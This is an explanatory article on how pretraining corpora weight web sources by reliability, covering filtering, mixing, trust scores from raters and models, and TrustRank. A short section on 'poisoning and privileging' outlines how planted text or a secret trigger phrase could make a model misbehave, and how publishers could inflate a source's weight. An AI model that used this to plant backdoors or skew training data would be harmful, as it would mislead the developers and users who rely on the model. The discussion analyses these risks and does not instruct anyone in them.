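# Weighting pretraining data by source reliability, and how the weights can be manipulated

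## Where source weights enter a training corpus

Weighting pretraining data by source reliability means giving text from more trustworthy websites and publications more influence over what a language model learns. Most of the pretraining corpus, the large body of text on which the model first trains, comes from the public web, which includes encyclopedias, court archives, content farms and joke forums. A source is the website, host or publication a document comes from, and its reliability is how often its factual statements are true. Its source weight is how strongly its documents count in training. Unlike reliability, which is a fact about the source, the weight is set by developers, sometimes as a side effect of other decisions, and people who want their own text to count for more have a reason to influence it.

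*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes pretraining as teaching a model to predict the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word, in a corpus of unstructured text. Given "The capital of Australia is", the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that does follow. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss on that token, and repeats this for trillions of tokens. No step checks whether the sentence is true. If some pages continue with "Canberra" and others with "Sydney", the probability the model learns to give each depends largely on how often each appears in training.

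### From web page to training text

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit foundation that crawls the web and lets anyone download the results. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, got 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens, from everything it had gathered before 2023. The source of a page already affects whether it is collected, because no crawler can fetch everything. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, explains that Common Crawl sets its priorities mainly by how prominent a host is in the web's network of links. A page that is never fetched has a weight of zero, even if a developer would have considered its source reliable.

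The crawler returns HTML, in which the text is mixed with menus and scripts, so the next step is to extract the text. Li and colleagues gained at least 2.5 points on their core benchmark score just by replacing Common Crawl's own extracted text with the output of better software. The URL is normally kept as metadata. The model doesn't see it unless the developer adds it back as a source label, a line of text before the document that gives its origin.

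*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models, describes in unusual detail how its developers filtered 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. They removed spam and adult sites with a URL blocklist, the bluntest kind of source weight. Rules about length, symbols, repetition and language then reduced the pool to about 39 billion documents. An allow list instead keeps only approved sources. Kandpal and colleagues, who wanted only openly licensed text, checked the 1,000 largest domains in their web collection by hand and kept those whose entire content carried a Creative Commons license. They were judging copyright, but developers could apply a list of sources vetted for accuracy at the same step.

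Deduplication comes next. Exact duplicates made up 67% of the remaining Olmo pool, and removing near-duplicates as well left 9.8 billion documents. If an article appears on its original site and on fifty sites that copied it, and the developer later weights by host, the choice of which copy to keep determines which host's weight the article receives. The Olmo developers kept the most recently crawled of the near-duplicates. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, had tested that choice at Nvidia and found that favoring older documents gave better average benchmark accuracy, 60.5% against 58.9%. Both rules select a copy by date, without identifying the original publisher.

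Many pipelines next apply a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document's text by its predicted usefulness for training. The classifier uses only the text, but it still weights sources in effect, because filtering on its scores keeps most pages from some sites and very few from others. Ostendorff ran ten classifiers, most of them of this kind, on three million pages from about 530,000 hosts and found that between 43% and 62% of the variation in scores was between hosts rather than within them.

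In mixing, the last step, each of N sources gets a weight, which Parmar and colleagues write as a_k. The weights add up to one, and each sets how often training draws on that source. Developers often think in epochs, or passes over the data, instead. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) uses the epoch count as the weight. A count above one means the developers deliberately up-sampled a source they valued, and zero means they looked at a source and left it out. Timing can matter too. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a run that switched to mainly high-quality datasets, including Wikipedia, for the last 6% of training.

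### Repetition as a weight

Apart from source labels, all of these levers are ways of setting the weights in one formula. Write ℓ(d, θ) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on document d, added up over its tokens, and s(d) for the source of d. Weighted training looks for the parameters that minimize

L(θ) = Σ_d w(s(d)) · ℓ(d, θ)

where w is the source weight. A document from a source with weight 4 pulls on the parameters four times as hard as one from a source with weight 1. A blocklist sets w to zero.

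A developer could multiply each document's loss by its weight, which is called loss scaling, but repeating documents is more common. Training on a document four times adds its loss to the total four times, which is nearly equivalent to a weight of 4, though not exactly, because the parameters change between repetitions. For a weight of one quarter, the developer trains on a random quarter of the source's documents.

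*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that resampling and loss scaling move the parameters in the same direction on average, but loss scaling can be much noisier. Suppose a group makes up a fraction f of the data and the developer wants it to count as a fraction a. The group's term in the variance of the updates is proportional to a under resampling and to a²/f under loss scaling, which is large when a rare group has a high weight. In a toy problem with a single parameter, the loss-scaled run started next to the correct minimum and ended up at the wrong one after a few steps, while the resampled run stayed near the correct one. Loss scaling also wastes computation on sources with low weights, since the model has to process a whole page to learn a fraction as much from it.

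Repeating a source can have a strong effect. Suppose a pool of 1 trillion tokens is 2% reference works (20 billion) and 98% general web pages (980 billion), and the training budget is 300 billion tokens. If both were sampled at the same rate, the model would train on 30% of each. The developer could instead have the model train on the reference works four times.

- Four passes over 20 billion tokens use 80 billion of the budget.
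- The remaining 220 billion tokens cover 220/980, or about 0.22, of the general web.
- A reference document therefore gets 4/0.22, or about 18 times, the exposure of an ordinary page.

Reference works now supply 27% of what the model reads, up from 2%. The general web pays for this, but each page pays little: its chance of appearing in training falls from 30% to 22%. (Getting the same mixture by loss scaling would make the reference works' variance term about 13 times larger.)

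A source's influence does not grow in proportion to its exposure, because repetition has diminishing returns. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared small models trained on repeated data with models trained on fresh text. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens dropped to half at around four or five passes for runs of up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and at around ten passes for runs of 300. These figures come from repeating a whole corpus, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of repeating one small source inside a large mixture. They also measure how well the model predicts new text. A fourth pass over a document could barely improve that and still strengthen the model's memory of the document's wording and claims, which is closer to the goal if the aim is to teach the model a source's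 facts.

### What developers have weighted for

Reliability is easily confused with text quality, popularity and truthfulness. Ostendorff uses "text quality" to mean a classifier's prediction of how useful a text will be for pretraining, which is only a proxy for benchmark scores. Popularity is how many people link to something, vote for it or visit it. Truthfulness is how far the trained model's statements are true, including on questions where falsehoods are common in its training text. Each of these can vary separately from reliability. A fluent, well-organized essay against vaccination may score high on quality and be wrong throughout, while an accurate table of rainfall measurements scores badly. A joke can get ten thousand votes, and a model trained only on accurate text may still guess wrongly about something the text left out.

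Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), a page outside Wikipedia needed a link from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of net votes. The GPT-2 team treated this measure of popularity as a sign that users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny" (quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*).

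For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered Common Crawl with a classifier trained on WebText, Wikipedia and books, so the Reddit votes behind WebText now helped to define text quality as well. The developers then sampled the datasets they viewed as higher quality more often. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that training on 300 billion tokens covered Wikipedia 3.4 times, an expanded WebText 2.9 times and the filtered Common Crawl 0.44 times. A Wikipedia article therefore got nearly 8 times the exposure of a filtered Common Crawl page, and a page with a few Reddit votes got between 6 and 7 times.

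Olmo 3 looks quite different. Its pool held 3.69 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and the main training mixture used 2.51 billion, which is about 0.68 of a pass. Web text averaged 0.55. Instead of deciding which sources deserved respect, the developers trained many small models on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicted benchmark performance from the mixture, and solved for the best one. Within the web text they sorted pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels and repeated the best-scoring pages, up to a limit of seven times. In the example they give, the model reads the top 5% of pages seven times and never sees the bottom 40%. At those rates a web page with an excellent text score would get about ten times the exposure of a Wikipedia article. (Wikipedia does return in the next stage of training, as 3 billion tokens of question-and-answer pairs that another model wrote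 from its passages.)

The classifier behind those scores was trained to favor text that resembles chatbot conversations, instructions with answers, and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, which is not a test of accuracy.

More recent corpora differ in whether they weight sources. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) gives a relative sampling rate for every part of its corpus. Reddit has the same rate as Wikipedia, books and academic papers, which is 8. English web pages have a rate of 4, 1 or 0, depending on a classifier's estimate of their educational value. The team compared 13 mixtures on Japanese benchmarks, using a smaller training budget. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run that used all its sources at the same rate, 0.89 of a pass, and repeated no documents.

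Experiments gave a practical reason to stop trusting intuition about prestigious sources. Li and colleagues added Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, academic papers and code to several sets of web text. This raised the core score by 2.2 points for a loosely filtered set but lowered it by 1.2 points for their own well-filtered set. They also trained quality classifiers on different kinds of good text. The classifier trained on Wikipedia led to a score of 35.7, compared with 41.0 for one trained on instruction answers and Reddit explanations. Parmar and colleagues found that setting weights by hand, based on intuitions about quality, worked less well than spreading weight as evenly as possible without repeating any data.

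The benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and common sense, so I don't think these results show that reliable sources are useless. The results give developers who optimize for such benchmarks little reason to favor an encyclopedia, but they don't show whether training on one makes a model less likely to repeat popular falsehoods.

### Poisoning and privileging

Once the texts in a corpus are weighted, people have two different reasons to interfere with it. One is to poison the model, which means making it do something specific that its developer would reject, such as repeating a false claim or misbehaving whenever a secret phrase appears. The planted text has to get into the corpus, and a higher weight helps, but the attack succeeds only if the finished model behaves as the attacker intended.

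A publisher, a company selling a product, or a government with a preferred account of its own history might try to privilege content, so that favored text counts for more than it otherwise would. The text may be accurate and already in the corpus. A reviewer who reads documents one at a time might spot poisoned text, but could read every page of a privileged source and find nothing wrong, because the problem is how heavily the source is weighted.

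In the worked example, a publisher with 1 billion tokens of ordinary web pages supplies about 0.07% of the tokens the model is trained on. If the publisher gets those pages into the reference group, its share rises to 1.3%, and every other general web page loses less than 2% of its exposure. A poisoner would also benefit from getting pages into the reference group.

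## How the reliability of a source is scored

Before a developer can put a source in the favored group, someone has to estimate its reliability, usually as a number called a trust score. People can produce a score by reading a site, software can compute one by checking a sample of its factual claims, or a model can learn to predict the scores people would give. Journalists and search engineers developed these methods to warn readers and rank results, long before anyone thought of using them to weight pretraining data, and those original purposes affect what the methods measure.

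### Ratings by people

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, describes how the company's journalists score news and information sites from 0 to 100. They apply nine tests, and a site gets either all of a test's points or none.

| Test | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't publish much false or seriously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
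| Corrects its errors | 12.5 |
| Keeps news and opinion apart | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its authors and gives their background or contact details | 5 |

A NewsGuard analyst writes up the findings and asks the site for comment if the site seems likely to fail a test. Editors and both chief executives then review the rating. NewsGuard calls any site that scores below 60 unreliable.

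The score mostly measures editorial practice and doesn't track accuracy very closely. A site that regularly publishes false claims would normally fail the two tests worth the most points, but if it passed the other seven it would get 60, which NewsGuard labels "Credible with Exceptions". A site whose every statement is true could get 57.5, and so count as unreliable, if it published no corrections, mixed opinion with news, and didn't name its owner, editors or authors. The test for corrections normally requires at least one a year, so an established site that never made a mistake could fail it. These are extreme cases, and a site full of falsehoods would probably fail on corrections or headlines as well. NewsGuard concedes that all-or-nothing tests may make the score less precise, and that professional outlets in dangerous places lose five points for withholding reporters' names to protect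 them.

Media Bias/Fact Check, a smaller independent rater, gives each outlet a factual reporting score and publishes the formula in its *Methodology* (August 2026). Failed fact checks count for 40%, sourcing for 25%, transparency for 25% and one-sidedness for 10%. The fact-check part counts failures without adjusting for how much an outlet publishes, so ten uncorrected failures in five years earn the worst mark whether the outlet published a thousand articles or a million. Reviewers must read at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories.

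A separate credibility rating gives up to four points for factual reporting, up to three for lack of political bias, up to two for traffic and one for having existed for ten years. A total of six or more means high credibility. In Media Bias Fact Check's own example, the *Bangkok Post* has a "mixed" factual record, worth one point, and reaches five in total after losing one for Thailand's limited press freedom. An identical paper in a country with a freer press would get six and count as highly credible, while a new, little-read site with a "high" factual record and a clear political slant would get four. A developer who wants to measure only reliability should therefore use the factual score rather than the credibility rating.

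Wikipedia's editors keep a list of sources that they have argued about repeatedly, so a specialist journal that nobody has questioned wouldn't appear on it. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) describes the list's five categories: generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated and blacklisted. The paper also explains that editors blacklist sites mainly for persistent spam rather than inaccuracy. In November 2025 the list had only 880 domains, according to *What did Elon change?* (2025), and editors didn't enforce it strictly. The list's own page, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, refers editors to the underlying discussions because the right answer depends on the context, and a training pipeline that reads only the category ignores this context.

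With so many different criteria, the raters might be expected to disagree. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 domains. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would mean that two sets rise and fall together perfectly. For NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, which had 1,691 domains in common, the figure was 0.81, according to Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*

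Raters substantially agree about which sites are more reliable than others, but not about where to draw the line between reliable and unreliable. Of the 60 domains that a panel of fact-checkers rated, 80% fell below 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with only 29% for another rater, Ad Fontes Media. Raters also disagreed sharply about some individual sites. The fact-checkers gave Common Dreams 0.03, while Media Bias/Fact Check gave it 0.75.

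Lin and colleagues then combined the six sets of ratings into one score. Most domains had ratings from only some of the sets, so they used a statistical model to estimate the missing ratings from the existing ones. They took the first principal component, which is the weighted combination that captures the most variation in the ratings, in this case 68%. Reuters scored 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, Breitbart 0.30 and Natural News 0.00. The scale runs from the worst domain in the set to the best, so 0.86 does not mean that 86% of the newspaper's statements are true.

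The aggregate has become the standard set of labels for automated methods, so its weak points matter:

- NewsGuard doesn't allow others to publish aggregates that include its ratings, so the public version omits them. The other five sets hold at most 9,714 domains between them, which leaves at least 1,800 whose published score depends on filled-in values.
- One of the six, the Iffy index, is a list of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had already rated as having low credibility, so the two are not independent. The team also gave every unlisted site the top Iffy mark. That is how whatdoesitmean.com got 1.00 there and 0.00 from the fact-checkers.
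- Out of several filled-in versions of the data, the team kept the one in which the raters agreed most. This can't have inflated the original correlations, but it makes the completed table look more consistent than it might be.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the ratings would not remove a bias shared by all the raters. They also did not compare the ratings with a count of true and false statements, which is what reliability means here.

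### Checking the facts on a site

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) defines a source's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct. Stating few facts does not lower a site's score as long as those facts are right.

Sixteen programs, called extractors, pulled triples such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA) out of web pages. Extractors misread pages much more often than pages misstate facts, so a simple tally of errors would count the extractors' mistakes against many sites. The method estimates what each page states, which statements are true, and how accurate the sources and extractors are. Each of these estimates depends on the others, so the method starts with default guesses and repeats four steps.

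1. For each triple that an extractor reports from a page, the method estimates the probability that the page really contains it. Let R be an extractor's chance of reporting a triple that is there, and Q its chance of reporting one that isn't. An extractor that reported the triple adds ln(R/Q) to a total, and one that didn't adds ln((1 − R)/(1 − Q)). With even starting odds, a total of t becomes a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−t)).
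2. For each question, such as Obama's nationality, it estimates how likely each answer is to be true. A source with accuracy A adds ln(nA/(1 − A)) to its answer's total, where n is the number of possible wrong answers. The method scales this vote by the probability from step 1, so a doubtful reading counts for less. It then raises e to each total and divides by the sum over all answers.
3. It sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the source's answers, again weighted by step 1.
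4. It re-estimates R and Q for each extractor.

Suppose extractors collect the birthplaces of an architect and a painter from three sites. Site A gives Porto for the architect and Ghent for the painter. Site B also gives Porto for the architect but doesn't mention the painter. Site C gives Lisbon for the architect and Bruges for the painter. Assume for now that the extractors read every page correctly, that each question has ten possible wrong answers, and that every site starts with an accuracy of 0.8, the default in the paper.

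Each site's vote is ln(10 × 0.8/0.2) = ln 40, or about 3.7. Porto gets two votes and Lisbon one. Raising e to each city's total gives 1,600 for Porto, 40 for Lisbon, and 1 for each of the nine cities that no site named. Porto's probability is therefore 1,600/1,649, or 0.97, and Lisbon's is 0.02. The two cities named as the painter's birthplace tie at 40/89, or 0.45 each. A site's new accuracy is the average probability of its claims.

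| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Site B | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Site C | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

In the second round, site A's vote has a weight of 3.2 and site C's only 1.1. Ghent rises to 0.67 and Bruges drops to 0.08, although there is no new evidence about the painter. Site C's answer about the painter loses because its mistake about the architect reduced the weight of its vote.

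If a weak extractor (R = 0.33, Q = 0.22) reported "Lisbon" but a strong one (R = 0.99, Q = 0.01) processed the same page and didn't, the total would be 0.4 − 4.6 = −4.2, and the probability that the page mentions Lisbon as the birthplace would be only 0.015. Site C's estimated accuracy would then depend almost entirely on the painter, and after the first round it would be 0.44 instead of 0.24.

The model treats sources as independent, so copying can mislead it. In the example, site B's near-perfect score comes entirely from agreeing with site A. If B copied from A, the method has counted the same evidence twice, and if both copied the same mistake from somewhere else, it wrongly scores the accurate site C as unreliable. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that detecting copying among billions of sources remained an open problem. The scores in the example are also far too extreme for a site with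 one or two facts. A refined version of the method therefore pools pages that have fewer than five triples with others from the same site.

The full run used 2.8 billion triples from more than 2 billion pages. About 119 million pages (less than 6%) and 5.6 million websites (about a fifth) had at least five triples that the method estimated were correctly extracted, enough for a usable score.

The team tested the estimates against Freebase, a large public database of facts. The average squared error in judging whether a triple was true fell from 0.105 to 0.054 when the team set the starting accuracies using Freebase instead of the default. Some of that gain may be circular, since Freebase also supplied most of the answers for the test.

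Dong and colleagues manually checked 100 random sites that had scored above 0.9 for accuracy and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film site repeatedly stating that the films are in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a high PageRank, a score for prominence among the web's links. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The scoring method therefore finds accurate sites that a popularity ranking would miss, but the team didn't do a similar check for accurate sites that it had wrongly marked down.

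This method comes closest of those described here to measuring reliability itself, but only for facts that fit the database's format, such as nationalities and dates of birth. Claims that a herb cures cancer or that a minister took a bribe usually don't fit. A health site could therefore score well by getting doctors' dates of birth right, even if its medical advice is dangerous.

### Predicting the ratings

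Human raters can't keep up with new sites, and most sites have too few extractable facts to check. The cheapest way to score the remaining sites is to have a language model rate them. Yang and Menczer tried this with nine models. According to a summary by Eldifrawi and colleagues, the models' ratings had a correlation of about 0.50 with those of experts, but 0.79 with one another. The models therefore share many of their errors, so combining their ratings would remove only some of them. Larger models tended to refuse to rate obscure sites, and smaller ones made more mistakes.

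A more recent model didn't do much better. Eldifrawi and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to sort 60 sites with recent content into low, medium and high credibility. Its ratings matched Media Bias/Fact Check's 56% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three older models with NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and found that the models associate credibility with particular wording, which is easy to imitate.

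The alternative is to train a model on sites that people have rated and apply it to the rest. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far. It uses Common Crawl to build monthly graphs of the web for October to December 2024, with domains as nodes and hyperlinks as edges. Each graph has between 45 and 51 million domains and at least a billion links after domains with fewer than three links are removed.

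The predictor uses each domain's text and links. For the text, the team took up to six pages of different lengths and had a language model convert them into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their content. For the links, they trained a graph neural network, which describes each domain by combining information from its neighbors, their neighbors, and so on. Including neighbors up to three steps away worked best in most of their tests. A small network then predicts a credibility score from both descriptions. The predictor is trained to match the aggregate scores from Lin and colleagues, and its error is the average distance from those scores on domains left out of its training.

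| Method (December 2024) | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Guessing the average for every domain | 0.167 |
| GPT-5-mini, given the domain name | 0.162 |
| Earlier method using link features (LightGBM) | 0.145 |
| Links only | 0.128 |
| Text only | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
| Links and text, averaged over three months | 0.107 |

Kondrup and colleagues report that error fell from 0.162 to 0.107. This comparison makes the new method look slightly better than it is, because the language model it starts from was barely better than guessing the average. The error is still about a quarter lower than that of the best earlier method. An error of 0.107 is roughly the difference between the aggregate scores of the *Washington Post* (0.82) and the *Huffington Post* (0.72). The largest single error was 0.515, which would be enough to place a respected newspaper among the conspiracy sites.

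GPT-5-mini also refused 330 of 1,722 requests (19%) when it had only the domain name, almost always because it had too little information about the site. With web search, it refused 5.6%. On the larger set of more obscure domains used for classification, it refused about 40% without search.

The classification task hardly tests reliability, though its results look even better, with accuracy rising from 56% to 85%. The task is to sort domains into credible and not credible, using 662,575 labels that the team assembled from existing lists. About 650,000 of these came from phishing datasets, which separate legitimate sites from fake ones that try to steal passwords. (The lists overlapped somewhat, so the phishing share of the final set could be as low as 94%.) Lists of misinformation sites supplied fewer than 5,000 domains and Wikipedia's source ratings fewer than 4,000. In most cases, "credible"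 just means that a site isn't an impostor, so a real newspaper that prints falsehoods every day would count as credible.

Kondrup and colleagues confirmed that phishing dominates by training the classifier on one type of label at a time and testing each version on the full mixture. The classifier scored 76.4% when trained on phishing labels alone, almost the same as the 77.4% it scored with all label types. With misinformation labels alone it scored 47.1%, worse than giving every domain the same answer. Such a classifier could help keep scam pages out of a corpus, but only the continuous scores are relevant to deciding how much a model should learn from one newspaper rather than another.

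### What one score per domain hides

All these methods except the finest-grained version of Knowledge-Based Trust give each domain a single score. Suppose a site has 900 news pages that are 95% accurate and 100 health pages that are 40% accurate. Its average is 89.5%, and a developer who repeats the site four times because of that average also repeats the health pages four times.

Low-rated sites can also carry accurate stories. Lin and colleagues note that these sites often republish stories from the Associated Press. If deduplication keeps the low-rated site's copy, as a rule based on crawl date could easily do, an accurate story gets that site's low weight. Platforms such as WordPress, Medium and Blogspot are even harder to score because each hosts many unrelated authors under one name. Lin and colleagues left these three out of their analysis because people don't usually think of them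 as news sites, and NewsGuard describes platforms without scoring them.

Scoring each page separately would solve this, but there is usually too little evidence per page. Eldifrawi and colleagues built a predictor that judges a domain from its articles, using a language model to check their facts, bias, headlines and use of propaganda. The dataset had only one Fox News article, which was accurate and neutral, so the predictor rated Fox News as highly credible, while Media Bias/Fact Check rated it "low". Among the results they examined closely, the predictor made no mistakes on domains with eight or more articles.

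Sites can also change under the same domain name, sometimes overnight when a new owner takes over. The same predictor gives more weight to recent articles, which raised its agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check from 83% to 88%. This weighting suits readers deciding whether to trust a site today, but a pretraining corpus can combine crawls from many years, and a score that describes a site in 2026 may be wrong for its pages from 2014. A developer would need dated scores matched to the date of each page.

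Scores that depend only on links may go out of date within weeks. When Kondrup and colleagues trained a links-only classifier on October's web and applied it to November's, its accuracy fell from 73% to 47.5%. Adding text to the classifier's input almost eliminated the drop.

Coverage is also very uneven across languages. Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, but *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (2023) found source lists in only 12, six of which volunteers were actively maintaining. *Bridging Social Media and Search Engines* (Williams, Carragher and Carley, 2024) notes that the domains in the Lin aggregate are largely in English. Media Bias Fact Check tailors its political scale to the United States but also uses that scale in its credibility ratings for sources in other countries.

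Even in English, most of the web has no rating. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* cover more than 35,000 sources, including television channels and podcasts, and the company says that these publishers account for over 95% of online engagement with news. A month of the CrediBench graph has around 50 million domains, so fewer than one in a thousand has a NewsGuard rating. The rated sites are larger than average, so they must supply a bigger share of the text than of the domains, but much of a pretraining corpus comes from forums, shops, manuals, hobby sites and other pages that no news rater would consider.

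The developer therefore has to choose a default weight for unrated sites. A weight of zero would discard most of the web, and full trust would repeat the mistake of the Iffy column, where an unlisted conspiracy site got the top mark. A neutral weight is safer, but then the ratings affect little besides news. Predicted scores could fill the gap, but the predictors were trained on news sites, and nobody has tested whether their scores are meaningful for other kinds of pages, such as a boiler repair guide.

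## How trust spreads along links

Most of the web has no reliability rating, but most of it has links, and a link carries a little information about the page it leads to. Trust propagation uses this information to extend a few human judgements to many unrated pages. People vet a small seed set of sources, and an algorithm passes trust from the seeds to the pages they link to, then to the pages those link to, and so on across the web graph, the network of hyperlinks between pages or hosts. Search engineers developed the idea to fight web spam, pages built to rank higher in search results than they deserve.

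### The random surfer

The best-known algorithm for trust propagation, TrustRank, is a small change to the older PageRank. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) presents PageRank as a measure of "the human interest and attention devoted to" web pages, and compares it to the behavior of a random surfer. At each step, the surfer follows a random link on the current page with probability c, and otherwise jumps to a random page on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run. c is usually 0.85, so the surfer follows between five and six links, on average, before jumping.

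PageRank is a form of centrality, which is any measure of how prominent a node is that uses links alone. (Betweenness, Katz and harmonic centrality are others.) Its formula is

r = c M r + (1 − c) u

- r is the list of PageRank scores, one for each page.
- M describes the links. If page j links to n different pages, the entry that leads from j to each of them is 1/n, and all of j's other entries are 0.
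- u describes the jumps. With N pages on the web, it gives each page 1/N.

Because r appears on both sides of the equation, a computer starts with a guess for r, calculates the right-hand side, and repeats the calculation with each new result until the scores barely change. Each page divides its score equally among its links, so a link from a page with three links passes on a hundred times as much as a link from a page with the same score and three hundred links.

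Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, kept the surfer but changed where the jumps land:

t = c M t + (1 − c) d

Here t is the list of trust scores, and d divides the jumps equally among the seeds and gives other pages none. A page can therefore receive trust only if a path of links leads to it from a seed. Each step along the path reduces trust by multiplying it by c, because a page five links away from a vetted site is less certain to be good than a page one link away. Dividing trust among a page's links reduces it further. Gyöngyi and colleagues defend this division by arguing that people who put hundreds of links on a page probably chose each one with less care.

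A web of five pages can show the difference. Page S is a seed that links to A and B, A links to B, and B links back to S. Pages X and Y are spam and link only to each other.

| Page | Links to | PageRank | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | A, B | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| A | B | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| B | S | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| X | Y | 0.20 | 0 |
| Y | X | 0.20 | 0 |

Under PageRank, a fifth of the random jumps land on each page, which adds 0.15/5 = 0.03 to its score. X also gets 0.85 of Y's score. By symmetry, X and Y have equal scores, so x = 0.85x + 0.03, which gives x = 0.2. No page outside the pair links to either one, yet both score higher than A, which has a link from a vetted site. This happens because a surfer who lands on X or Y by chance bounces between them until the next random jump.

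Under TrustRank, all the jumps go to S, so the surfer never reaches X or Y. If S has a score of s, A gets 0.85 × s/2 = 0.425s. B gets the same amount from S plus 0.85 of A's score, for a total of 0.786s. S gets 0.85 of B's score plus 0.15 from the jumps, so s = 0.668s + 0.15, which makes s about 0.45. B scores higher than A because two trusted pages link to it, without anyone having compared what A and B say.

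### Choosing the seeds

A seed is most useful if many other pages can be reached from it, so Gyöngyi and colleagues looked for candidates using inverse PageRank. This is PageRank with every link reversed, which gives high scores to pages that lead to many others. In the five-page web, S scores highest at 0.24, followed by B at 0.23. X and Y score 0.20 each, ahead of A, so people have to vet the candidates before any trust spreads from them.

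The same thing happened on the real web. The researchers grouped the several billion pages in the AltaVista search engine's complete August 2003 crawl into 31,003,946 sites. Spam was very common among the sites with the highest inverse PageRank, partly because some spammers had copied an entire web directory with all its links. From the top 25,000 sites, the researchers kept the roughly 7,900 that appeared in a major web directory. They examined the first 1,250 by hand and chose 178 as seeds.

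A seed site had to be free of spam and controlled by a clearly identifiable organization, such as a government body, a university or a company. The team added the second requirement because such sites were less likely to deteriorate. Neither requirement involves checking whether a site's content is true. A developer who wanted trust to reflect reliability rather than respectability would need different seeds, perhaps sites that had done well in fact checks.

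### How well it removed spam

To compare TrustRank with PageRank, Gyöngyi and colleagues sorted the sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 buckets, each holding 5% of the total score. The top bucket had 86 sites and the bottom one had 5 million. They drew 50 sites at random from each bucket, 1,000 in all. Of the 748 they could use, 135 were spam. They then made TrustRank buckets with the same numbers of sites as the PageRank buckets.

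Spam made up almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second PageRank bucket and reached 50% in the ninth and tenth. The top five TrustRank buckets had almost no spam. Under TrustRank, spam sites from the second PageRank bucket fell by an average of seven buckets, while reputable sites mostly stayed where they were.

TrustRank was much less effective at separating good sites from spam further down the ranking. The top ten TrustRank buckets held 55% of the good sites in the sample, but 14% of the sites in them were spam, not far below the 18% in the sample as a whole. The eleventh bucket was 31% spam. More than 13 million sites, over a third of the web graph, had no incoming links, so they scored zero unless they were seeds.

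This matters more to a developer choosing pretraining text than to a search engine, which mostly needs clean results at the top. A corpus draws heavily on obscure pages, which TrustRank sorts worst. Using its scores directly as source weights would remove millions of harmless sites only because nobody had linked to them.

The evaluation also depended on the judgement of one person, Gyöngyi, who classified the sample after learning from search-engine experts how they identified spam. The unusable sites included 43 that the team couldn't assess, mainly East Asian ones for which it had no translation.

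### Variants

The spam pages X and Y have a TrustRank of zero, but so would an honest new page with no incoming links. Anti-TrustRank provides evidence against particular pages by starting from known spam and spreading distrust backwards, from each page to the pages that link to it, on the assumption that whoever links to spam is probably a spammer. It uses the TrustRank formula with every link reversed and all the jumps going to spam seeds. With X as the seed, X gets a distrust score of 0.54 and Y gets 0.46, while S, A, B and the honest new page get zero. Spam pages with a high PageRank make good seeds because many pages lead to them. However, a decent forum also picks up distrust when a spammer posts a link on it.

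TrustRank's scores also mix trust with prominence. A small honest site gets a low score because few pages link to it, and it may rank below a prominent spam site that has gained links from a few good pages by deception. Spam mass deals with this by measuring how much of a page's PageRank comes from untrusted pages. PageRank can be divided this way because every visit by the surfer can be traced to the page where the last jump landed, so a page's PageRank is the sum of contributions from all pages on the web.

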